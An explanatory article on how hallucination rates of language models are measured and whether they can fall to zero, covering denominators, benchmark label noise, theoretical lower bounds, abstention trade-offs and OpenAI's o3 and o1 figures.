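# How often AI systems still make things up after mitigation: reasoning models and retrieval-augmented tools

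## What a hallucination rate counts

Large language models, the programs that write the text in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes state false things as fact. They may give the wrong date for a treaty or cite a court case that never took place. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. Developers have spent several years trying to eliminate hallucinations, and have lowered the measured rate on many tests. People who rely on these systems for legal or medical work also need to know whether the rate will fall to zero or level off above it. The published figures are hard to interpret on this point because two documents can use the term "hallucination rate" for measures of different things.

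### How a model produces text, and what developers do about errors

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next word from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It learns to do this in pretraining, when its developer runs it over a very large amount of text and adjusts it until it predicts the next word well. None of that text is labeled true or false. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that bigger models trained on more text stop making mistakes in spelling and matching parentheses because these follow regular patterns, but a fact like a pet's birthday can't be predicted that way. A model that doesn't know the date can still produce a plausible one. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one researcher's dissertation, the chatbot gave three different titles,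 all wrong.

A reasoning model goes through a further stage of training called reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets it problems, scores its attempts, and adjusts it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The resulting model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied GPT-5, describes reasoning models as learning to try different strategies and recognize their own mistakes. This helps when a second look would catch the error. It helps much less with the pet's birthday, which the model cannot work out by thinking longer.

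In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a database or the web for documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The documents make a true answer more likely but don't guarantee one. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Freedonia. The retrieved page says that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital, but the model names one anyway. ChatGPT searches the web by default, but many programs that call OpenAI's models do not, so the company reports error rates both with and without browsing. A test that allows neither search nor documents is called a closed-book test.

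Developers have five main ways to bring the rate down:

- They can give the model more knowledge, through larger models and more or fresher training text.
- They can train it to reason before it answers.
- They can train it to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know".
- They can supply documents through retrieval.
- They can check the answer afterwards, for instance with a second model that looks up each claim.

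Abstention works only as well as the model can estimate its own reliability. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, so about 75 of every hundred answers given with 75% confidence should be correct. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked OpenAI models for a confidence figure with each answer. Answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, but the models' stated confidence was consistently higher than their accuracy.

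### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that an AI system presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it relies on. A statement can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A specialist in document summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a specialist in general question answering would not, since it is true. Liu and colleagues therefore want every tester to specify in advance the reference for judging whether claims are true and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

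A fabrication is a hallucination that names something that does not exist, such as an invented paper. A misgrounded answer cites a real source that does not support the claim, so a reader who checks only that the source exists will miss the error. Fabrications can be a small part of all hallucinations, though they attract the most attention. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) sorts 59 errors in medical answers that experts had confirmed. Invented attributions made up 10.2% of them, and wrong numeric thresholds made up 42.4%.

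The words "presents as fact" also exclude errors that a system expresses doubt about. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only a confident error should be called a hallucination, because an answer that admits doubt gives the reader a reason to check it. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. The choice of definition changes the count. For example, OpenAI's SimpleQA test grades a reply as incorrect if it adds a wrong name to the right one and then says "I am not totally sure", whereas the stricter definition treats that reply as an expression of uncertainty.

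Kim and colleagues also split confident errors into two types. They ask the model the same question again in other words, with other instructions, or with other settings for how it picks its words, without adding hints. If any version gets the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, meaning that the model had the knowledge but misapplied it. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation, and the model probably lacks the knowledge or cannot reach it. If no version is right but the model expresses doubt in at least one, they do not count the case as a hallucination. The labels stabilize after about ten rephrasings. Further rephrasings can turn a confabulation into an illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit. When Kim and colleagues re-ran 14 published methods on two models, the mitigation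 methods worked far better on illusions than on confabulations, which stayed the hardest type to correct even with outside knowledge. If that holds more widely, the errors that remain after mitigation will be harder to correct than the ones it removed.

### Toward zero, or toward a floor

The residual rate is the hallucination rate that remains with a given mitigation in place. A floor is a rate above zero that a method cannot get below, however much its developers improve it.

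Suppose five successive models score 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5% on the same test. The rate is falling toward zero, halving each time with no sign of where the halving will end. If the models instead score 40%, 20%, 12%, 10% and 10%, the improvements shrink and the rate levels off at about 10%. Both series start with 40% and 20%, so comparing one model with its predecessor cannot distinguish them, however large the improvement. Most developer announcements make this kind of comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that model's safety documentation, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% against GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. A single cut of that size is consistent with either pattern.

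A floor, the lowest hallucination rate a method can reach, applies only to that method. A model working from memory may have a floor that retrieval would lower, and retrieval may have its own floor because documents are missing or the model misreads them. Measured rates that stop falling are evidence of a floor but don't prove one, since the next technique may reduce them further. A mathematical proof can establish a floor as long as its assumptions hold.

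A system can also reach a hallucination rate of zero by answering nothing, so a falling rate is an improvement only if the system still gives useful answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested an instruction to abstain combined with a further check on the output, using 50 questions. The hallucination rate fell to between 0% and 4% on three OpenAI models, but two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

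### Three denominators

SimpleQA, a test built by Wei and colleagues, consists of 4,326 short questions with one answer each, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. A grading model marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. In a 2025 post, OpenAI compares two small reasoning models on the test, o4-mini and its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last three are calculated from them by division.

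| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

Out of 100 questions, the newer model attempts 48 and gets 26 wrong, which is 54% of its attempts. It declines the other 52, so it fails to give the right answer on 78, and wrong answers make up 33% of those failures. The older model attempts 99 and gets 75 wrong, or 76% of its attempts. It fails to give the right answer on 76, and wrong answers make up 99% of those failures.

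The newer model's rate is about 65% lower than the older one's as a share of all questions, but only 29% lower as a share of the questions each model answered. Per hundred questions, the newer model abstains on 51 more, gives 49 fewer wrong answers and gives two fewer right ones. That is an excellent trade, but when the newer model does answer these questions, it is still wrong more than half the time.

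The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of older models. In the 2024 results of Wei and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku declined 75.3% of the questions and got 19.6% wrong, while GPT-4o declined 1.0% and got 60.8% wrong. Haiku's error rate over all questions was about a third of GPT-4o's, but over the questions each model attempted, Haiku was wrong about 79% of the time and GPT-4o a little over 60%.

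All three measures are in use, and two of them share a name. OpenAI's GPT-5 card reports "hallucination rates" of 0.26 and 0.75 for the two small models, as a share of all questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, uses the same term for the third measure, i / (p + i + a), where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of abstentions. Because this formula leaves out correct answers, it isolates what a model does when it does not know. That is useful, but it can mislead a reader who takes the rate for the chance of meeting an error. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

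The paper on output-boundary misclassification defines a hallucination as an answer given where the model should have abstained. On its stress test of 100 questions without supporting evidence, every answer therefore counts as a hallucination, even if it happens to be true.

For someone reading a chatbot's answer, the share of attempted questions answered wrongly is the most relevant figure, because it indicates how far to trust that answer. The share of all questions answered wrongly comes closer to measuring how many errors a system gives its users. Both figures describe only the questions in the test, and testers tend to pick hard ones. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four sample answers from OpenAI's models got it wrong. OpenAI drew the prompts for its August 2026 figures from cases where its models are most likely to hallucinate, and warns that the results "do not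 reflect production prevalence".

### From one claim to a whole answer

Each SimpleQA question has a single fact as its answer, but most real answers contain several claims. A tester can measure either the share of claims that are false (the per-claim rate) or the share of answers with at least one false claim (the per-response rate).

Suppose that 1% of a model's claims are false, that each answer contains ten claims, and that errors are independent. The probability that all ten claims are true is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so about 9.6% of answers contain at least one false claim. In general, with a per-claim rate p and n independent claims, the per-response rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% per-claim rate, about 26% of answers with thirty claims contain a false claim, as do about 63% of answers with a hundred.

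A rate of 1% per claim is realistic for good models with web access. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, from the GPT-5 system card, shows lowest rates of 0.6% to 1.0% across three sets of questions that call for long answers.

The weak assumption is that errors are independent. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM gave from supplied documents. Twelve of the 40 contained a hallucination, and the hallucinations tended to cluster. For a given error rate per claim, clustering lowers the rate per answer. In the extreme case, where a bad answer is false in all ten claims and every other answer has no false claims, 1% per claim is also 1% per answer. The rate per answer for the hypothetical model above could therefore be anywhere between 1% and 10%.

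Real measurements fall inside such a range, though they mix in a second difference. For prompts representative of actual ChatGPT use, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these figures for two reasoning models:

| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error, major or minor | 4.5% | 12.7% |
| Answers with at least one major error | 4.8% | 22.0% |
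| Correct claims per answer | 7.2 | 7.7 |

If errors were independent, those per-claim rates would put at least one error, major or minor, in roughly 29% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and 70% of o3's. The measured rates are far lower, partly because errors cluster and partly because the second row leaves out minor ones. OpenAI's headline figure for gpt-5-thinking is either 65% fewer false claims than o3 or 78% fewer answers with a major error, depending on the row. A model can also lower its per-response rate by saying less, but the last row shows that answers shrank only slightly, so brevity explains little of the improvement.

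### When the test itself is wrong

As hallucination rates get low, errors in the test start to matter as much as errors in the model. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions and looked into every disagreement with the answer key. They estimated that about 3% of the test's questions are faulty, for example because two reputable websites give different dates. A model with perfect knowledge could therefore still get about 3% wrong, and if successive models leveled off there, they would have reached the lowest rate the test can measure. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found enough noisy and incorrect labels that they built a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

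Longer answers need a checker, usually another language model, and checkers make mistakes in both directions. For its production figures, OpenAI used a model with web access, and human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of the claims. When staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. In the cardiology study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, by contrast, the automatic checker flagged 606 errors, of which 284 were real hallucinations and 235 were the checker's own mistakes. The remaining 87 came from guidelines that differed from each other or from an outdated version. A system with no hallucinations would therefore still have shown a rate well above zero. The study offers a partial remedy by running four versions of the system on the same questions. When the checker flagged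 the same item in all four, the error was real 56.4% of the time, against 26% when it flagged the item in only one.

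## What the proofs say about a minimum rate

Three theoretical results dominate the discussion of whether hallucination has a minimum rate. Two are statistical and concern models that have only been pretrained. The third comes from computability theory, the mathematical study of which problems a computer program can solve at all.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. They distinguish systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from a rule that a model can learn, from arbitrary facts, which do not. Their theorem covers only arbitrary facts, such as the pet's birthday in the previous section or, in their own example, what a woman named Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday, where, and why.

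The minimum rate depends on how many arbitrary facts are missing from the training text. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 building on an idea of Alan Turing's, infers their share from the facts that are present. Suppose a naturalist has recorded n animal sightings and wants the probability that the next one will be a new species. She can get a good estimate by counting the species she has recorded exactly once and dividing by n. This works because a sighting removed at random from her records can stand in for the next one. It is new compared with the remaining sightings only if its species appears nowhere else in the records, and the probability of that is the number of species recorded once divided by n.

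Suppose that the training text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday. Of these, 800 concern 100 famous people, with eight statements each, and the other 200 concern 200 people whose birthday the text gives only once. The singleton rate is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, so here it is 200/1,000, or 20%. (Two-thirds of the 300 people appear only once, but the rate is a share of statements.) By the Good-Turing estimate, the next birthday statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday the text never gave.

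A base model learns to write text with the same mix of statements as its training text, so about 20% of the birthday statements it writes will be about people whose birthdays were not in that text. It can only guess those dates, and a guess is right one time in 365. About 19.9% of its birthday statements will therefore be false, even though every statement it learned from was true.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound turns this reasoning into an inequality. With a probability of at least 99%,

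hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ plausible false ones) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. Calibration has a special meaning here. It usually compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, but Kalai and Vempala compare how often a model produces statements with how often they occur in real text. Take all the statements that a model produces with a probability of one in a million. If the model is calibrated in this sense, those statements occur in real text, on average, one time in a million.

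Most of the other assumptions make the model's task easier. Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, every document is true, the world never changes, and no prompt is misleading. Real training text contains errors, which would probably raise the rate. The proof depends most on regularity, the assumption that once the training data is fixed, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If Alexa Wilkins eats the same sandwich every day, regularity fails, and a model could learn her habit and make fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real-world features missing from their analysis might lower the minimum.

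The third term on the right can be large enough to make the inequality uninformative. For lunches, the false combinations of person, food, place and date vastly outnumber the true ones, so the term is close to zero. For birthdays, there are only 364 false dates for each true one, so the term is 300/364, or about 0.82. That is well above the singleton rate of 0.2, so the inequality guarantees nothing about the birthday example. The intuition behind the example still holds, but this version of the proof is too loose to confirm it.

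Kalai and Vempala also give a weaker version that does not assume that unseen facts occur equally often. Its error term grows with the amount of training data. *Innovation* (2026), a paper that derives additional lower bounds, points out that this version no longer guarantees a minimum rate once the number of training documents passes roughly the number of unseen candidate statements for each true fact. For birthdays, a few hundred documents would be enough.

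Kalai and Vempala show that a stronger theorem could not raise the minimum much above the singleton rate, by constructing a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than that. The model, which would be useless as a chatbot, memorizes what it has seen and produces unseen statements at random, at a frequency equal to the singleton rate.

The theorem implies different minimum rates for different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated base model should get about half of its statements about lunches wrong. References to books and articles should have a low singleton rate, because a published paper usually appears in several places, such as its author's CV, a university page and a few indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that there is no statistical reason a model must invent papers. They suggest that invented references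 may instead come from limited capacity, since a model has to store much more than titles. If so, the best-known kind of fabrication has no proven minimum rate, even in base models.

### Judging an answer and producing one

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and Vempala with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extends the result to models that receive a question and may reply "I don't know". It is the paper behind OpenAI's post of the same title. Its central idea is that a model that produces only valid answers must, in effect, be able to tell valid answers from invalid ones. If judging answers is hard for some type of question, producing valid ones must be at least as hard.

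To make this exact, the paper sets up a judging task. Half the items are valid answers that occur in the training distribution, and half are plausible wrong answers picked at random. The language model serves as the judge. It accepts an answer if its probability of producing that answer is greater than 1/E, where E is the number of plausible wrong answers. (If questions differ, E is the smallest such number for any question.) The theorem is then

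error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − V/E − δ,

where V is the largest number of valid answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the model and the training distribution in the total probability that each gives to the answers the judge accepts.

The proof handles the judge's two possible mistakes separately:

- The judge accepts a wrong answer. Each wrong answer makes up 1/(2E) of the judging task, but the model produces this one with a probability above 1/E. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misjudgment rate.
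- The judge rejects a valid answer. The model gives each rejected answer a probability of at most 1/E, so the rejected valid answers receive at most V/E in total. But a calibrated model must give all the rejected answers together about as much probability as the training distribution does. Whatever the valid ones do not absorb goes to wrong answers.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, the developer could improve the model's predictions by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted answers up or down, and a model that has finished pretraining should have little left to gain this way. The paper cites tests on multiple-choice questions that found GPT-4 well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

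In the birthday example, the judge can do no better than chance on people whose birthday it has never seen. If questions about those people make up 20% of the total and the judge makes no other mistakes, it misjudges 10% of the items. Doubling that gives 20%. Each question has two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

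The paper's full theorem for arbitrary facts also subtracts a sampling term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the theorem gives no minimum error rate for a thousand examples, a minimum of 7.7% for a million, and 18.9% for a billion. It therefore does establish a minimum for birthdays in a base model, whatever the architecture or training algorithm, as long as the model is calibrated.

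The same inequality covers errors that don't come from missing facts. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of..." in the same way, because the last two words are identical. If both sentences are equally common, and the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", the model is provably wrong at least 50% of the time. This minimum applies only to trigram models, since a model that can look further back can complete both sentences correctly.

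Reasoning can remove this type of minimum error rate. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Reasoning does not bring the same improvement on birthdays the model did not see in training.

### Why tests reward a guess

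Pretraining explains where hallucinations come from. Developers then train the model further, partly to remove them, and the OpenAI paper offers a separate argument for why some survive. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". The paper shows that under this rule a guess can only help, whatever the model believes about the right answer. A model that is 1% sure of an answer, for example, expects to gain 0.01 points by giving it and nothing by abstaining. The paper surveyed ten widely used tests, including exams in science and mathematics and a test of software repair, and found that nine score this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

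The proposed remedy is a penalty for wrong answers, which the test states in its instructions. The tester picks a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect a score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides gives p − pt > t − pt, and adding pt to each leaves p > t. The model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The table applies the formula to two levels of confidence:

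| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

The rule would change which models look best. On the SimpleQA figures in the previous section, o4-mini scores 24 and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 if only right answers count. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Both would have scored higher, at 0, by declining every question.

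Some exams for people already penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET, and the American SAT did in earlier years. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang want the penalties added to the tests that developers already compete on, because another specialized hallucination test would have little influence alongside dozens that reward guessing. They also want each question to state the confidence threshold. One model can then be best at every threshold, and a tester can check whether it becomes more cautious as the threshold rises. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one can each be best under some penalty, so no ranking is fair to both. In a May 2026 presentation of the OpenAI work, Vempala called tests that state the threshold "open rubric" evaluations.

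This argument concerns incentives and sets no minimum rate. The mathematics is simple and correct, but whether test scoring is the main reason hallucinations survive later training is an empirical question that a survey of ten scoring rules can't settle. Experiments that train models to abstain test this more directly. If the diagnosis is right, the part of the hallucination rate that scoring causes is not a fixed minimum, since developers can change what they reward.

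### Questions that defeat every program

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the much broader claim that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts. It treats a model as a program that turns any input text into an output text, and the truth as a function that assigns exactly one correct output to every input. Under its definition, a model hallucinates if, however many examples it has trained on, its output still differs from the truth on at least one input.

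Their proof uses diagonalization, the technique with which Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in one direction and all the questions in the other, and write down each model's answer to each question. Then define the truth so that it disagrees with model 1 on question 1, with model 2 on question 2, and so on. With three models, three questions and two possible answers, the table might look like this:

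| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A | B | A |
| Model 2 | B | B | A |
| Model 3 | A | A | A |
| Truth | B | A | B |

Each model is wrong on the question that shares its number. Xu and colleagues then strengthen the construction by making the correct answer to question i differ from the answers of models 1 through i. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every later question, so each model is wrong on infinitely many questions. Both versions assume that a program could generate the list of models, which holds for all existing language models because their running time is bounded. A single model of any kind can be treated as a list with one entry, so there is always some set of correct answers on which it fails infinitely often.

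The proof's weakness is that it starts with a list of models and then constructs a truth that contradicts them answer by answer. It shows that no training procedure can succeed in every conceivable world, but not that a given model must fail on the facts of the actual world. The constructed truth also has little in common with what people ask about treaties or drug doses.

Xu and colleagues give examples of real tasks that a model cannot do. Existing models run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, which is 1,024 for ten letters and about 1.1 trillion for forty. A model that claims to have produced the complete list of forty-letter strings is wrong. Some other examples, such as deciding whether a set of numbers has a subset with a given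 sum, are impossible for these models only if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. These limits concern heavy computation and explain none of the false dates and citations that make up most complaints about chatbots.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

A model can make infinitely many errors that are still a tiny share of its output. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this reply to the computability argument in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the argument's conclusion and strengthen it by proving that there is a single ground truth on which every possible language model fails infinitely often. They also prove that the probability of a hallucination can be brought arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long users' inputs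 tend to be.

The two results are compatible because the computability theorem is about how many inputs a model gets wrong, not how often users enter them. A model that answers every input of up to 100,000 characters correctly and every longer one incorrectly fails on infinitely many inputs. But if only one input in a million is longer than 100,000 characters, its error rate is one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues compare this with Shannon's coding theorem, a foundation of modern communications, which also allows errors on sets of messages whose probability approaches zero. They conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, the data or the algorithm is at fault.

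This rules out the computability theorem as an explanation for the rates testers measure. It gives much less reason to expect those rates to fall soon, because it depends on the condition "given enough good training data". Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how the truth is structured. Without structure, a model can't infer an answer it has not seen, so "enough" must in effect mean that nearly every question users will ask has already appeared in training. The share of questions that have not appeared is what the Good-Turing estimate measures. The optimistic and pessimistic theorems therefore depend on the same quantity. They differ in whether they hold the training data fixed or let it grow without limit.

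How fast that share shrinks depends on how many obscure facts there are. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections of data, a constant fraction of the entities appear exactly once, even as the collection grows. The singleton rate can still fall, because it divides by the number of statements rather than entities, but this pattern can make the decline very slow. If the frequency of the i-th most common fact is proportional to 1/i^1.1, the singleton rate falls roughly as N^−0.09, where N is the number of training statements. Ten times as much text would reduce it by about 19%, and halving it would take about 2,000 times as much. A base model's minimum rate would therefore hardly change in practice, although it would approach zero in theory. The decline would be faster with a thinner tail of rare facts.

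### Systems that abstain or look things up

None of the three results prevents a system from reaching a rate of zero by declining to answer. The OpenAI paper gives a counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate. It describes a program that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. The program says "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text, so it is not calibrated in the sense the statistical theorems use, and their minimum rate does not apply to it.

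The 2025 theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, but permission to abstain is not enough to escape the bound. A calibrated base model abstains about as often as its training text does. It has to abstain more often than that, which later stages of training can teach it to do. The theorem therefore limits base models but does not settle how low the hallucination rate can go in commercial products built from them. Kalai and Vempala explicitly warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

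The computability theorem fails for a similar reason. If "I don't know" were always acceptable, a program that gave that reply to every input would never hallucinate, so no ground truth could make every program hallucinate. The theorem therefore needs a ground truth under which "I don't know" is wrong for infinitely many questions. Xu and colleagues recognize that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but reply that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. That formal world may not match the real one.

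Abstaining has a price in unanswered questions. Suppose that a model faces 100 questions and judges its own reliability perfectly. It is 99% sure of its answer to 50 of them and 80% sure on another 30, and on the last 20 it has almost no chance of being right. These are the results it can expect under different thresholds:

| Answers when confidence exceeds | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempted questions |
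|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.5 | 26.5 | 0 | 26.5% |
| 75% | 73.5 | 6.5 | 20 | 8.1% |
| 90% | 49.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.0% |
| 99.5% | 0 | 0 | 100 | none attempted |

The first 20 refusals remove three-quarters of the errors and lose almost no right answers. The next 30 remove six more wrong answers but lose 24 right ones. Reaching exactly zero errors would mean declining every question. A confidence threshold t limits errors to at most a share 1 − t of the answers the model gives, and that limit reaches zero only when t = 1. Abstention can therefore bring the error rate as low as a developer chooses, but the loss of right answers rises steeply as the rate approaches zero unless the model also learns more.

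A separate line of theory finds that a model can avoid errors by writing a narrower range of sentences, much as it can by declining to answer. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, considers a model that learns a language from examples and then has to produce new valid sentences in it. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid sentences or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. The second failure is called mode collapse.

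The proofs are more favorable to systems that look things up. The OpenAI inequality still applies to them, but a system that finds the right document can judge which answers are valid, which lowers its misjudgment rate and therefore the minimum hallucination rate. When the search finds nothing useful, the incentive to guess remains. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to hallucinate when it works from a document the user supplies, because a checker could compare each statement with the document and filter out the unsupported ones. None of these theorems implies that research tools that search a database before answering must give misgrounded answers, so whatever rate auditors find in them reflects imperfect search, reading or checking.

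Xu and colleagues also exempt lookup from their computability argument, saying that the theorem does not apply to models that receive information about the truth from an outside source. The exemption is limited, because a finite database of questions and answers is formally no different from more training examples and helps only with the questions it covers.

All these escapes assume that a model can detect when it is unsure, or at least when it needs to look something up. That assumption is most plausible when the model lacks the fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions where they often had the fact. Each question described one of two similar scientists and included a fact that ruled out the other. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate the theory of special relativity and asks whether this is Enrico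 Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may still choose Einstein because its training text links him so strongly to relativity. Across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, without search, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the two names were the only options. The models made many of these errors even though they answered questions about the relevant facts correctly when asked them separately.

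Hu and colleagues built the questions as traps and made the models choose between two names, so the rates are weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary use or what they would do if they could abstain. But the singleton rate does not cover this type of error, because the models had the facts and misapplied them. A developer who added every missing fact to the training text would still have to deal with these errors.

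## Tests from memory: reasoning models against their predecessors

The theorems in the previous section imply that a model answering from memory can make fewer false statements about obscure facts only by learning more of the facts or declining to answer more often. Closed-book tests measure how far successive models have done either. In the best-known result, from April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model, o3, answered more questions about people correctly than the earlier o1 but also gave twice as many wrong answers.

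### The o3 episode

OpenAI (2025) published the figures in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model released on the same day. All three models are reasoning models, so the card compares a later reasoning model with an earlier one. OpenAI tested them on SimpleQA and PersonQA, two sets of questions designed to elicit hallucinations. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people. OpenAI does not say whether the models could search the web, but o3's score of 49% on SimpleQA suggests that they could not.

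In the table, the "right" and "wrong" rows are OpenAI's accuracy and hallucination rate, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA: neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| PersonQA: wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| SimpleQA: right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
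| SimpleQA: wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA: neither | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| SimpleQA: wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 48% | 51% | 80% |

The calculated rows depend on what the hallucination rate is a share of, which OpenAI never states outright. It appears to be a share of all questions, including those the model declined. The card describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but if that were the denominator, accuracy and hallucination rate would add up to 100%. For o1 on PersonQA they add up to 63%, and no pair adds up to more than 100%, which fits shares of all questions with the declined ones making up the remainder. OpenAI's later post on hallucination supports this reading, since it gives o4-mini an abstention rate of 1% on SimpleQA, matching the remainder after the card's 20% accuracy and 79% hallucination rate.

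On this reading, o1 attempted 63 of every 100 PersonQA questions and o3 attempted 92, while wrong answers rose by 17, from 16 to 33. If o3 had attempted its 92 questions with o1's error rate of 25.4%, it would have given 23.4 wrong answers, 7.4 more than o1. If it had attempted only 63 questions with its own error rate of 35.9%, it would have given 22.6, or 6.6 more. The remaining 3.0 come from the two changes happening together. If those are divided equally, about 8.9 of the 17 additional errors come from attempting more questions and 8.1 from being wrong more often per attempt.

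The second number does not show that o3 had become worse at questions o1 could handle. Suppose o3 gave the same answers as o1 to the 63 questions o1 attempted, and also answered 29 of the 37 that o1 declined, getting 12 right and 17 wrong. Its totals would be the ones OpenAI reported, 59 right and 33 wrong, and its error rate per attempt would have risen only because the questions o1 declined were harder. o3 may also have done worse than o1 on some of the original 63 and better on the rest. OpenAI published only totals, which fit either case.

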